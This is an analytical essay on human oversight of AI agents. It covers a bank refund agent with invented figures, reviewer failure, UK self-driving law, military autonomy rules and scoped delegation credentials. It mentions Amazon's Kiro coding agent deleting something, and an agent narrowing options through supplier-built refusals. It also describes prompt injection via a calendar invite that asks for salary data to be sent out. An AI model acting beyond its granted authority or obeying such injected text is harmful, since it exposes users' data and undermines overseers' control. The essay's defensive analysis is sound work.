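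The following figures are invented, but they show how much this can matter.

| Type of complaint | Share of payments | Agent makes a mistake | Reviewer misses the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-exchange fees | 10% | 11% | 90% |
| Everything else | 90% | 1% | 30% |

On average the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, or 21 payments a day. If these mistakes were spread evenly over all complaints, the reviewer would miss 36% of them, or between seven and eight a day. She actually misses about 13, because the agent's mistakes are concentrated in the complaints where she is least likely to notice them.

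The formula also gives the bank a way to test whether her errors are independent of the agent's. The bank could slip payments with known mistakes into her queue, chosen without regard to which payments the agent tends to get wrong, and compare how often she misses those mistakes with how often she misses the agent's. In this example, she misses 36% of the planted mistakes and 63% of the agent's, a ratio of 1.75. A ratio of 1 would mean that her errors were independent of the agent's.

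Ghanem observes that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of the machine. The bank could hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own, at least for a sample of payments, although this is slower. A second human reviewer would not necessarily solve the problem. Ghanem recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes. Likewise, the same blurred photograph may fool both of the people who must confirm a biometric identification under Article 14.

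Baum and colleagues treat it as an open empirical question how well people can inspect an agent's work as its volume grows, and at what point they lose vigilance. The published record on the controls themselves is also thin. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, consisting of 46 research papers and 17 other sources such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. They looked for clear descriptions of each control:

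| What the document made clear | Documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent's access to tools is controlled | 40 |
| What monitoring records exist | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can stop an action | 6 |
| Whether the check is independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to recover from a wrong action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge it | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that were unusually rich in technical detail, so vague marketing material alone does not explain the low figures. But the figures cover only what the documents disclose, and firms may have controls they do not describe. A buyer such as the bank would still struggle to learn from public sources where its reviewer could step in.

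### When the overseer takes the blame

A reviewer who cannot prevent mistakes can still be blamed for them. M. C. Elish called this problem the moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the organisations behind it. Medsker and Virmani applied the term to Amazon's outage.

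With the reviewer in place, the bank's records of the €150 refund show that she approved it, but not that she had 24 seconds and a misleading summary. Without her, an internal inquiry would probably have examined who configured the agent, but it may now stop once it has identified her. The supplier also benefits, because it can argue that the software only made a recommendation and a trained employee made the decision.

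Fink, who has written a legal commentary on Article 14, worries that the overseer may become a "liability sponge". A customer would normally sue the bank, however, so the reviewer is more likely to face disciplinary action than a claim for damages.

An overseer can still be accountable for her decisions. It would be fair to hold her to account if she had four minutes and the price list but approved the refund without checking it. If the bank gave her only 24 seconds, more of the responsibility lies with the manager who set the workload.

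In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) proposes shifting the burden from the individual to the institution, which would have to evaluate an AI system and justify its use, then submit that justification for democratic review and approval. A private bank has no democratic body to review its justification, but its board could require evidence that reviewers catch the agent's mistakes before accepting their approval as a safeguard. The test with planted mistakes would provide some evidence. The board, rather than the reviewer, would then decide whether to rely on her.

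### Asking a person less often

One response to this arithmetic is to review only some payments. Shi and DiFranzo recommend concentrating human attention before actions that are consequential, are hard to reverse, involve high uncertainty, or affect people other than the user. Ghanem proposes similar criteria for deciding how much autonomy to allow: how serious the consequences are, whether the action can be undone, how urgent it is, how easily someone can verify the result, and whether an adversary might interfere.

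Suppose the bank lets the agent make most payments alone and escalates 105 a day to the reviewer, which gives her four minutes for each. Suppose also that she misses only one mistake in ten at this pace. The result depends on which payments are escalated. If they are chosen no better than by chance, about two of the day's 21 mistakes reach her and about 19 go through, which is worse than the 13 that went through when she hurried through every payment. If the escalated payments include 14 of the mistakes, only about eight go through. With these figures, escalation reduces the number of mistakes that go through only if at least nine of the 21 are among the escalated payments.

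Calibration is therefore crucial, and the original refund shows why it is difficult. If the bank escalates only the cases where the agent is uncertain, it will miss those where the agent is confidently wrong. Escalating by amount would not have caught the refund either, since €150 is below the limit. A rule that escalated every refund of a fee found in the bank's price list would have caught it, but only if someone had thought of that rule beforehand.

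The bank could have a second AI system do the reviewing. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic repeated its vending machine experiment with better models and better oversight tools, including a second agent that acted as chief executive. Results improved substantially at Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost money at the Wall Street Journal. Several things changed between the two rounds, so it is unclear how much the second agent contributed. Ghanem also cites research by Goel and colleagues, who found that different models' errors are becoming more correlated as the models improve. An AI reviewer may therefore share the agent's mistakes. An ordinary program that compares each fee with the price list would not share them, and it might handle this type of complaint better than either a person or a model.

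Ghanem accepts that technical checks can replace people in much of this work, but he reserves three functions for humans: authority over the specification used to judge machines, accountability, and the power to halt the system as a last resort. The reviewer at the complaints desk has little authority over the specification, because she judges payments by rules that others wrote.

### Deciding before the agent acts

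Baum and colleagues argue that reacting to an agent's actions cannot be enough for oversight. If the principal reviews each action, she defeats the purpose of having an agent, and if she reviews only overall patterns, she may discover harm after it has happened. They therefore propose adding "anticipatory" oversight, in which the principal sets the conditions before the agent starts work.

One example is an agent that manages the correspondence of a research group's leader. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, either that the slot is taken or that the request came late. Over a week, however, it mostly turns away students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader would have objected to this pattern, but she could not have seen it from any single refusal.

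To prevent this, she writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda. For the bank's complaints agent, it might contain:

- **purposes:** settle complaints fairly, and do not pay where the bank owes nothing;
- **authorisation boundaries:** no more than €200 per payment, and only for an error that the bank's records confirm;
- **considerations:** treat similar customers alike, and do not reward persistence;
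- **escalation triggers:** ask a person if the disputed fee matches the price list, or if refunds of one type suddenly increase.

The agent then works within the agenda, and the principal later inspects the results and revises the agenda. The approach keeps the reviewer, who has to step in when the triggers require it. It also gives the bank a place to record choices that would otherwise exist only as a number on a settings page. How software might enforce such an agenda is a separate question.

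Baum and colleagues suggest that an agenda can support the abilities listed in Article 14. A deployer's duty to write one might fall under Article 26, though they leave open whether writing it could count as a substantial modification and make the deployer a provider. If it did, the bank could perversely face heavier duties for supervising its overdraft agent more carefully.

The proposal also changes what an overseer can fairly be held answerable for. Baum and colleagues argue that the principal must explain a harm within the scope of her role even if she was not at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. She is to blame only if she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse. The reviewer with 24 seconds had no comparable opportunity, so on this account the person who set the terms should answer first. That seems a better way to allocate responsibility than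 the moral crumple zone, provided that person really did set the terms. Baum and colleagues concede that employers and regulators may dictate part of an agenda to the person who writes it.

They also take seriously the objection that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control. A bank could approve a well-written agenda every year, file the inspection reports and never change anything. They reply that the framework makes such pretence easier to identify, but this is true only if someone outside the routine looks for it, for instance by checking whether an inspection has ever led to a revision.

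Nobody has yet shown that the approach works. Baum and colleagues present it as a philosophical account and believe that current agents probably do not meet its technical requirements. The agenda must be able to express reasons as well as rules, people must be able to inspect the agent's conduct against it, and revisions must reliably take effect. They conclude that organisations should postpone using high-risk agents if anticipatory oversight is necessary for them and these requirements cannot be met. An organisation that considers ordinary limits and well-chosen escalation sufficient would not accept that anticipatory oversight is necessary.

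The bank faces a more basic difficulty because it must decide who has authority before anyone can exercise it in advance. Baum and colleagues developed their account for a single person who supervises her own agents, and they say it needs further work before it applies to cases where the principal is an institution. The research leader can write an agenda because the correspondence is plainly hers. At the bank, the complaints committee, the risk team and the head of complaints could each claim the right to write one, and they might disagree about whether the agent should refund a fee that was correct but badly explained.

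## Who is in charge of vehicles, robots and weapons

At the bank, more than one person or committee could claim the right to set the agent's terms. British law on self-driving cars leaves less room for such a dispute, because a government minister must permit the automation before anyone relies on it, and a named company is then responsible for it. Cars, factory machines and weapons are a good test of whether rules alone can assign authority, because governments regulated them long before anyone built an AI agent.

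### Self-driving cars in Britain

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise a vehicle, or a type of vehicle, that passes a "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must have a feature that can drive it safely and legally without a person controlling it or watching the road in order to step in. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

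A vehicle passes only for particular locations and circumstances, which its authorisation must specify. If a car passes for motorways in dry weather but fails for country lanes in snow, its authorisation would cover only motorways in dry weather. The Act divides responsibility for an authorised vehicle among three parties.

| Party | Who it is | Main responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity | Usually a company, such as the manufacturer | Ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test |
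| User-in-charge | A person in the vehicle who could take control but is not driving | Taking over when the vehicle asks |
| Licensed no-user-in-charge operator | Usually a company that oversees journeys with nobody ready to drive | Detecting problems during the journey and responding to them |

Every authorised vehicle must have a self-driving entity at all times. The entity must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. An authorisation takes effect only when the minister enters it in a public register that identifies the entity, so anyone can look up which company is responsible.

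Part 2 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives. If the car speeds or runs a red light while it is driving itself, she commits no offence. This immunity does not cover her own condition, so she can still be prosecuted for being drunk, and she remains responsible for unpaid tolls. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car so that it drives itself outside its authorised limits.

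The hardest moment is when the car hands control to the user. If it approaches roadworks it cannot handle, for example, it issues a "transition demand", which asks the user to take control within a set time. As far as is reasonably practicable, the minister's requirements must ensure that the user can perceive the demand, even if they have a disability, and has enough time to prepare and take over. The car must drive safely and legally in the meantime, alert the user again when the time runs out, and respond safely if they still do nothing.

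If she has not taken over by then, her immunity ends, even if the car is still driving itself. This could make her a moral crumple zone, but the Act lets her keep her immunity if the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her lack of response. She only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The EU AI Act's human oversight rules have no comparable provision on time. Under the British approach, a bank could not give its reviewer 24 seconds for a check that takes four minutes.

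A court will need to know exactly when the car issued its demand and who was in control. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies access to such data as one of the most significant unresolved issues for insurers.

A vehicle needs both an authorised feature and a licensed operator to make a journey with nobody in a position to drive. Anyone who uses a vehicle this way on a road without them commits an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills someone. The Act goes further than the liability rules that apply to the bank by punishing a lack of permission even if no harm results.

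Individuals can also be liable, but mainly for what a company tells the government. The minister may require a company to nominate a consenting individual to be responsible for this information. If the company supplies false safety information, that individual also commits the offence unless they took all reasonable precautions. The Act makes a company responsible for how the car drives, so it does not necessarily identify the employee who decided the car was ready.

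All five authority questions still have an answer. The minister permits the automation, sets its limits and can change them. He can suspend an authorisation while he investigates a suspected problem, and can withdraw it after a single traffic infraction. During a journey, the user-in-charge can take control, or the operator must respond. Afterwards, the self-driving entity, the operator and sometimes the user are each accountable for a different part of what happened.

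### A scheme that has barely started

The minister cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. According to the National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles* (2026), the government began consulting on ten draft principles on 17 June, including one that a vehicle should drive itself only within its design limits. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* explains that in October the Department for Transport still had to analyse the responses and expected to consult on the wider framework around the turn of the year. Britain therefore had no authorised self-driving entities or users-in-charge then. Approved vehicles are expected to be used more widely from 2027, according to Mondaq's article.

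A separate permit scheme for self-driving taxis and buses is further along. The Department for Transport's *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) announced the regulations in April, and most of the relevant part of the Act came into force on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Operators can now apply to join a pilot, and the first journeys are expected in 2026, as Business Motoring's *Government opens applications for self-driving taxi operations* (2026) reports. Operators also need consent from local transport authorities.

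The Act is still the best evidence that rules can assign authority over an autonomous machine. But no court has yet had to decide whether a user ignored a handover request, and no minister has had to withdraw a popular car's authorisation.

### What general-purpose agents lack

Driving is a bounded task. Traffic law already settles most of what a car may do, and under the draft principles the machine can be compared with a careful and competent human driver. The state decides who may drive on public roads, so a minister clearly has the right to permit or refuse automation in advance. The law can also require a company with enough money and skill to remain responsible for the vehicle.

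A general-purpose AI agent fits this model badly. It might draft a letter and then move money, and its user chooses these tasks after the sale. Nobody could list the circumstances in which it is safe without turning it into a narrower product. No established standard defines a careful and competent assistant, and a minister has no good reason to approve a private bank's refunds.

The method transfers better to a particular use of an agent. The bank's complaints committee could take the minister's place and authorise the agent to issue refunds of up to €200 for errors that the bank's records confirm. The authorisation would cover that task, not the language model. The committee could enter the authorisation in a register, name the manager responsible, and suspend the authorisation if the agent paid a customer who was owed nothing. Handing over to a person would be easier than in a car, because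 the payment can wait until someone responds. The Act therefore shows that rules can close an authority gap, but not that existing rules have closed it for AI agents.

### What a robot can do and what it may do

Most rules for robots concern product safety. The EU's Machinery Regulation sets health and safety requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine. It covers industrial robots and autonomous mobile machines, such as driverless warehouse vehicles. According to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), the regulation applies generally from 20 January 2027. It requires a machine whose control software evolves to stay within its defined movement space and the task its manufacturer has defined.

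*ARC* points out that international robot standards similarly cover matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, not whether a robot can recognise the limits of its authority. A care home that buys a robot meeting every safety requirement would still have to decide whether the robot may enter residents' rooms at night.

*ARC*, which the company Wybe Labs published as a preprint in September 2026, proposes a way to make that decision. It defines capability as what a system can do, and permission as what it may do in a given place, with given people and under given supervision. Suppose a care home resident says to a robot, "Give me my insulin." However well the robot can hand it over, it should decline, call the nursing staff and record the request.

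The proposal has three layers:

1. **Model validation.** A Google DeepMind benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether the AI model respects physical safety constraints.
2. **System certification.** An independent body assesses the complete robot on eight dimensions, including whether it recognises when it should not act. Wybe Labs calls this scheme CRAB.
3. **Operational authorisation.** A grant under another Wybe Labs scheme, LEA, permits one robot to perform one class of task at one site, with a named person responsible.

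A robot that moves boxes alone in a warehouse would need a new grant to deliver meals in a care home, probably at a lower level of autonomy. The grant also depends on how closely the robot works with people. For example, it may be allowed to help someone physically only under live supervision. Robots that keep learning on site have a lower maximum level of autonomy than robots whose software stays fixed. If a robot's results get worse, its grant is automatically suspended and drops one level of autonomy. This addresses drift that point-in-time approval misses.

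*ARC* illustrates this with a meal-delivery robot and invented scores. The robot averages 857 but scores only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the example's minimum of 750, so it starts on a provisional grant under supervision. To earn more autonomy, it needs at least 400 supervised hours at the site, no more than 0.25 interventions caused by its behaviour per 100 hours, correct use of its fallback procedure at least 98% of the time, and no unresolved incident involving an injury or near miss.

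The intervention threshold is stricter on paper than in practice. Over exactly 400 hours it allows one intervention. A robot that really needs 0.5 interventions per 100 hours, twice the limit, would need two on average. If interventions occur independently of one another, the probability that it needs no more than one is

e⁻² × (1 + 2) ≈ 41%.

Two in five such robots would therefore meet this condition by luck. A longer trial would reduce that share but take more of the care home's staff time. *ARC* acknowledges that its thresholds are proposals that nobody has validated.

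The paper does not test the scheme as a whole either. It relies mainly on ASIMOV-2.0, an earlier Google DeepMind study, and reports that every major model in that study violated constraints at least 30% of the time. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which date from 2025, so newer models may do better. The result supports testing robots before use, but it does not show that certificates and grants would prevent accidents. Wybe Labs has a stake in that question because it created two of the three layers.

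The Automated Vehicles Act already applies *ARC*'s distinction between capability and permission to cars. A car that passes the self-driving test has shown it is capable, but the Act says only that the minister "may" authorise it, and the permission is limited to certain places and circumstances. *ARC* adds permissions for particular workplaces and an automatic loss of autonomy when results worsen.

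It is less clear who gives the permission. *ARC* has the site operator and the named responsible person evaluate the third layer, subject to any applicable oversight. In the meal-delivery example, the same parties apply for the grant. *ARC* deliberately leaves open who may issue, suspend and revoke credentials. If a care home manager can approve her own application, the grant identifies someone who answers for the robot but provides no independent check on her decision to use it.

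### Judgment and control over weapons

In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last reissued in January 2023, names the officials who approve autonomous weapons. It defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most need approval before formal development and again before the armed forces field them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. The deputy secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a ship against incoming missiles.

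These officials decide whether the military may build and field a type of weapon, while commanders decide when to use it. The directive sets a broad standard for commanders' decisions. The people who command or operate a weapon must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force (quoted in AP, *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

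The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander who studies an area, concludes that it contains only enemy tanks and releases a weapon there for two hours has arguably exercised judgment, even if nobody can call it back. Many campaigners and governments prefer "meaningful human control", which they usually take to mean that people can predict what the weapon will do, restrict where and for how long it operates, and intervene. The commander may not have met that standard. Sparrow would add that blaming her becomes less fair the more the weapon chooses its own targets.

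Judgment and control differ mainly in timing. Judgment can end when the commander releases the weapon, whereas control suggests that some authority continues afterwards. A requirement to intervene would be difficult to meet for a system that has seconds to stop a missile, and "meaningful" control is hardly more precise than "appropriate" judgment. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) also describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

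On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's 2023 directive and told the department to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", AP reported. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg story, gives a 90-day deadline, which would have expired in early September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is probably still current.

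*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April without announcing it. The doctrine anticipates a shift from systems where a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts can be accurate, because the doctrine's chapter concerns future systems. But a person who only monitors may have little real authority at the speed the doctrine anticipates, and the word "appropriate" leaves room to argue that monitoring is enough.

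The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a memorandum of 30 September that gives one office a central role in coordinating investment in autonomous systems and planning a new command for them. This reorganisation will not necessarily settle who decides what a weapon may attack, which is a separate question from who decides what the armed forces buy.

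International talks have not produced binding rules either. On 21 November 2026, at the end of a conference in Geneva, members of the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

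Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a measure. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the lack of a binding agreement a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Such a treaty would limit what governments may permit, but each government would still have to decide which of its officers may use the weapons that remain lawful.

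### When the supplier sets the limits

A military that buys its AI from a company has another problem, because the company can restrict what the system does. In a public dispute in 2026, Anthropic wanted contractual assurances that the Pentagon would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the Pentagon be free to use it in any way it considered lawful. According to AP, Anthropic sued after Trump tried to stop federal agencies from using its Claude model and Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk.

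Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, argue from this case that a state should retain "decision sovereignty". By this they mean control over six elements of an AI-supported decision:

- which outputs may inform which actions;
- how the system distributes tasks among models and reviewers;
- which version of a model runs, and when it changes;
- what the system refuses or escalates;
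- what it records;
- who gives final approval for an action.

A supplier can weaken this control without intending harm. It may build refusals into the model, change the model in an update, withdraw the service, or withhold the reasons for a refusal. The armed forces may also adapt their habits to whatever the model does well. An officer who approves every action could then be choosing from options the supplier has already narrowed. The bank is in a similar position if its supplier can raise the refund limit with an update.

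Wei and Shu propose treating commercial models as replaceable parts. The model produces analysis in a standard format, and state-owned software routes it, applies the state's constraints and records what happens. The model can never trigger a consequential action itself, because an authorised person or institution must first approve it. If a supplier withdraws, the military switches to another model or continues with reduced capability. This design would keep the final decision away from the supplier, but it is hard to reconcile with a doctrine in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

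There is no evidence yet that the design works. Wei and Shu say their argument is conceptual. They base it on a framework called the Energetic Paradigm, whose internal methods they treat as trade secrets and do not publish. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether a model could be replaced during an operation without disrupting it. A useful trial would withdraw one supplier's model during an exercise and measure how much performance, record-keeping and human approval suffered.

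The proposal also takes the state's side in the dispute that prompted it, because control over refusals would let the state remove a supplier's restrictions, including ones that protect civilians or prevent unlawful surveillance of citizens. A democratic government has a stronger claim than a private company to decide how its army fights, but that claim is more persuasive if a court or legislature can restrain the government. Wei and Shu require approval by "authorized institutional actors" without specifying who they should be. Their design could settle whether the state or its supplier has final authority and still leave unclear whether a general, a minister or a parliamentary committee would exercise it for the state.

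## How a person passes limited authority to an AI agent

Whoever holds the right to decide, whether a minister or a bank's complaints committee, still has to pass a limited part of that right to the software. The easiest way is to lend the agent somebody's login. Suppose a complaints employee gives the agent her username and password so that it can pay refunds. The bank's systems cannot distinguish the agent from her, so it can now do everything she can, including reading any customer's statements, changing addresses and paying far more than €200. The bank's records will also show all of it as her work.

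*Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for delegation to agents, defines "full delegation" as letting an agent act for someone without constraints. An employee who lends an agent their login in effect does this, even if they only meant it to handle refunds. An API key, a fixed code that one program uses to access another, has a similar weakness. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that anyone who has such a key can use it, so the service cannot tell the intended agent from an attacker's program.

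*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) sets a higher standard, under which a third party such as the payment system should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the specific action. A borrowed login allows none of these checks, because the payment system treats the agent as the employee.

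### The confused deputy

Giving an agent broad powers is dangerous even if nobody steals its credentials, because the agent can become a confused deputy. This is a program that uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it, because the program cannot determine which of its powers apply to which request. Suppose a customer adds to her complaint, "Please also send me the latest statements for account 4417", and the account belongs to her former husband. She has no right to see them, but the agent can read every account and may treat the request as part of its task. If it does, the records system will receive a valid credential and release the statements.

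The problem is much older than AI agents, but Surapani and colleagues give three reasons why agents make it harder. A language model's choices are probabilistic and depend on the text it is given. Authority is spread over people, agents and services. The attacker's request arrives inside an email or document that the agent is supposed to read, rather than as a direct command. They therefore treat prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in such material redirect an agent, as a failure of authorisation as well as of the model.

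In one of their examples, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and an invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. If the assistant's authority covers only reading that week's calendar, a check outside the model blocks both the salary lookup and the email, without needing to recognise the text as malicious. Limiting access to the complainant's own accounts would have protected the former husband in the same way.

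Narrow authority protects less against deception that stays within its limits. A customer who falsely claims that the bank has already confirmed its mistake may still receive €150, because the agent is meant to pay refunds of that size.

### From a decision to a credential

Suppose the complaints committee decides that the agent may refund incorrect fees. A sound delegation would then go through six steps:

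1. **Identify the parties.** The principal is the bank, acting through its committee. The agent needs an identity of its own, linked to an owner.
2. **State the terms.** The action is a refund, the resource is the compensation account, and the limits are €200 per payment and €2,000 a day. The purpose is to correct a fee error that the bank's records confirm. The authority expires when the complaint closes.
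3. **Issue a credential.** The bank's software puts these terms into a token, a digital document whose signature reveals any later alteration.
4. **Check it at the resource.** Before money leaves, the payment system compares the proposed refund with the terms.
5. **Record its use.** The record links the payment to the agent, the token and the committee's decision.
6. **Revoke it.** The bank withdraws the authority when the task ends or the committee changes its mind.

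The purpose of a task is the hardest term to put into a credential. OAuth, the established standard for giving software access to online accounts, expresses permissions as broad "scopes", such as the right to read files. A published extension can carry structured details of a particular transaction, but Surapani and colleagues found no shared vocabulary for a task's purpose. A language model could translate "settle this complaint fairly" into precise terms, but it would then be helping to write its own permission, and a manipulative complaint might cause it to request too much access. Surapani and colleagues suggest having a person approve the proposed terms, or preparing templates for common tasks. Templates would suit the bank, since most fee refunds are alike.

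A person can give the credential to an intermediary instead of the agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one such system, MiniScope, in which the intermediary keeps the reusable credentials and handles the agent's requests. An attacker who deceived the agent could still make it request a bad payment, but could not make it reveal the credential.

Simultaneous requests can also exceed the daily limit. Suppose the agent has already paid €1,800 and two copies of it request €150 and €120 at the same moment. Each request fits within the remaining €200, but together they total €270. *Provable Authority* (2026), a protocol for checking the authority of people and agents, prevents this by reserving the amount against the limit before it issues a single-use credential. The first request reserves €150, leaving €50, so the second fails.

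Revocation ends an agent's authority before its token expires. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which deals with agents that act inside their users' accounts, argues that revocation should invalidate active credentials and stop pending actions without closing the account. Surapani and colleagues propose a test in which a user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws the task after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail. A payment already on its way when the bank revokes the authority is a harder case, and the bank would need a rule about whether to recall it.

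### Passing on less, never more

The complaints agent may itself delegate work to another agent. Attenuation is the principle that a delegate can receive less authority than the delegator has, or the same amount, but never more. If A₀ is the set of actions the bank has authorised for the complaints agent, and A₁ and A₂ are the sets held by the next two agents in the chain, then

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂.

Suppose the complaints agent, which can pay up to €200, passes complaints about card fees to a sub-agent with a limit of €50 per payment. The sub-agent's effective limit is the smallest in the chain, €50. It could not have paid the mistaken €150 itself, but it could have returned the case to the complaints agent, which had the authority to pay it. If the complaints agent tried to grant the sub-agent a limit of €500, the payment system should still block any payment above €200.

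A macaroon is a token to which its holder can add restrictions, such as a lower amount, an earlier expiry or a particular recipient. With one, the complaints agent could make the €50 version without going back to the committee. Surapani and colleagues also describe Biscuit tokens, in which each added block can only narrow the permission. The payment system can apply these restrictions only if it can interpret them.

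A computer can easily verify that €50 is less than €200. It is much harder to determine whether "goodwill payments to loyal customers" is narrower than "refunds of confirmed errors" (it is not). *Overlaying Governance* leaves such comparisons of meaning to each field of application. Attenuation also limits each delegate separately, so ten sub-agents with €50 each could pay €500 on a single complaint unless they share a budget. Software therefore has to check the sequence of payments as well as each payment.

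Revocation is more complicated when several agents share a sub-agent. If the bank's card-disputes agent uses the same sub-agent as the complaints agent, withdrawing the complaints agent's authority should not necessarily disable it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme called VERA, which cancels a single delegation link and preserves access to a shared agent as long as another independent path of authority remains valid. The disputes desk can therefore keep working, but revoking one grant does not switch off the sub-agent.

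### What current systems can carry

Surapani and colleagues derive seven requirements from their review of 89 sources and apply them to two kinds of system that firms can deploy today. One combines OAuth with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open specification for connecting agents to tools. The other is Amazon Bedrock Agents, a managed platform. The second column below applies each requirement to the bank.

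| Requirement | What it would mean at the bank | MCP with OAuth | Amazon Bedrock Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The bank can trace a refund through every agent to a person | Partial | Substantial |
| Explicit delegation | The terms are in a form that the payment system can check | Substantial | Partial |
| Attenuation | A sub-agent never receives more authority than the agent above it | None | None |
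| Aggregation bounds | The agent cannot combine permitted data to learn more than the complaint requires | None | None |
| Temporal validity | Authority ends with the task, not just at a set time | Substantial | Substantial |
| Runtime enforcement | A control outside the model can refuse the payment | Substantial | Substantial |
| Tamper-resistant audit | Nobody can secretly alter the record of who authorised what | Partial | Substantial |

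These ratings are based on published specifications and documentation, not on audits of working systems. They are also generous on human authority. Bedrock is rated "substantial" for attributability because it links every call to the agent's role, but the call does not identify the person the agent acts for. For a hypothetical task shared between two organisations, Surapani and colleagues found that none of the requirements were covered, mainly because the organisations have no common identity system, vocabulary or log.

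They recommend different procedures for different levels of risk. An agent can perform low-risk reading with a narrow token and a log. For medium-risk operations, the service or a gateway in front of it should check both the agent and the user. Five kinds of action need fresh approval from the owner of the authority:

- messages to outsiders
- changes to permissions
- payments
- deletions
- deployments of software

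The list would have covered the deletion by Amazon's coding agent Kiro, but it also covers almost everything the complaints agent does. A €150 refund is a payment, and the email to the customer about it is a message to an outsider. If a person has to approve each one, the bank's reviewer again has 24 seconds per case. Surapani and colleagues consider the right number of requests an open research question.

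The paper's own example of a travel agent suggests a looser reading. A user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday and delegates authority to spend up to $1,500. A sub-agent finds a flight for $847. Software must check the amount, the destination and the card's ownership before the sub-agent charges the user's card, but in the example the user doesn't approve the purchase a second time. The paper's general description of owner approval also allows "human or policy authority", so an owner might approve a class of payments through a rule. The committee could adopt a rule that approves refunds of up to €200 for confirmed errors and have a person decide the rest. The committee's important act of approval would then be adopting the rule.

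Surapani and colleagues found no standard way for a token to carry the chain of delegation from the user to the sub-agent, or to show how the authority narrowed along it. They also found no standard way to revoke that authority during a task.

### A responsible person for each act

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) proposes a way to link every act by an AI agent to a responsible person. Its AAM/5C model, a design for the computer systems of large organisations, separates four functions. A language model proposes an act, a component with fixed rules decides whether a signed policy allows it, another component issues a token, and a checkpoint verifies the token before the act takes place. No agent can issue or renew its own token. Each token works once, lasts between 300 and 800 milliseconds, and records the authorised act, its scope and the identity of the responsible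 person.

At the bank, the token for the €150 refund might name the head of complaints, which would be better than a record that identifies only "complaints-agent-3". But Goujon allows half a second for the whole authorisation, including about 80 milliseconds to validate the responsible person's identity. The head of complaints can't examine the payment in that time, so her name shows that she is accountable for the refund, not that she considered it. Unless she had a say in the policy, she could become another moral crumple zone.

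The decision comes from the people who adopt the policy. In Goujon's scheme, an engineer drafts the policy and two other people must sign it, one responsible for objectives and one for auditing. He also allows "capability envelopes", which permit acts of low or moderate criticality in advance and remain usable if the deciding component fails. No specific person is responsible for an act under an envelope, so he attributes it to the policy's co-signatories. This seems more accurate for routine refunds too, although Goujon would not let the bank use an envelope for them if it classed them as highly critical because of their financial effect. Irreversible acts would need human validation.

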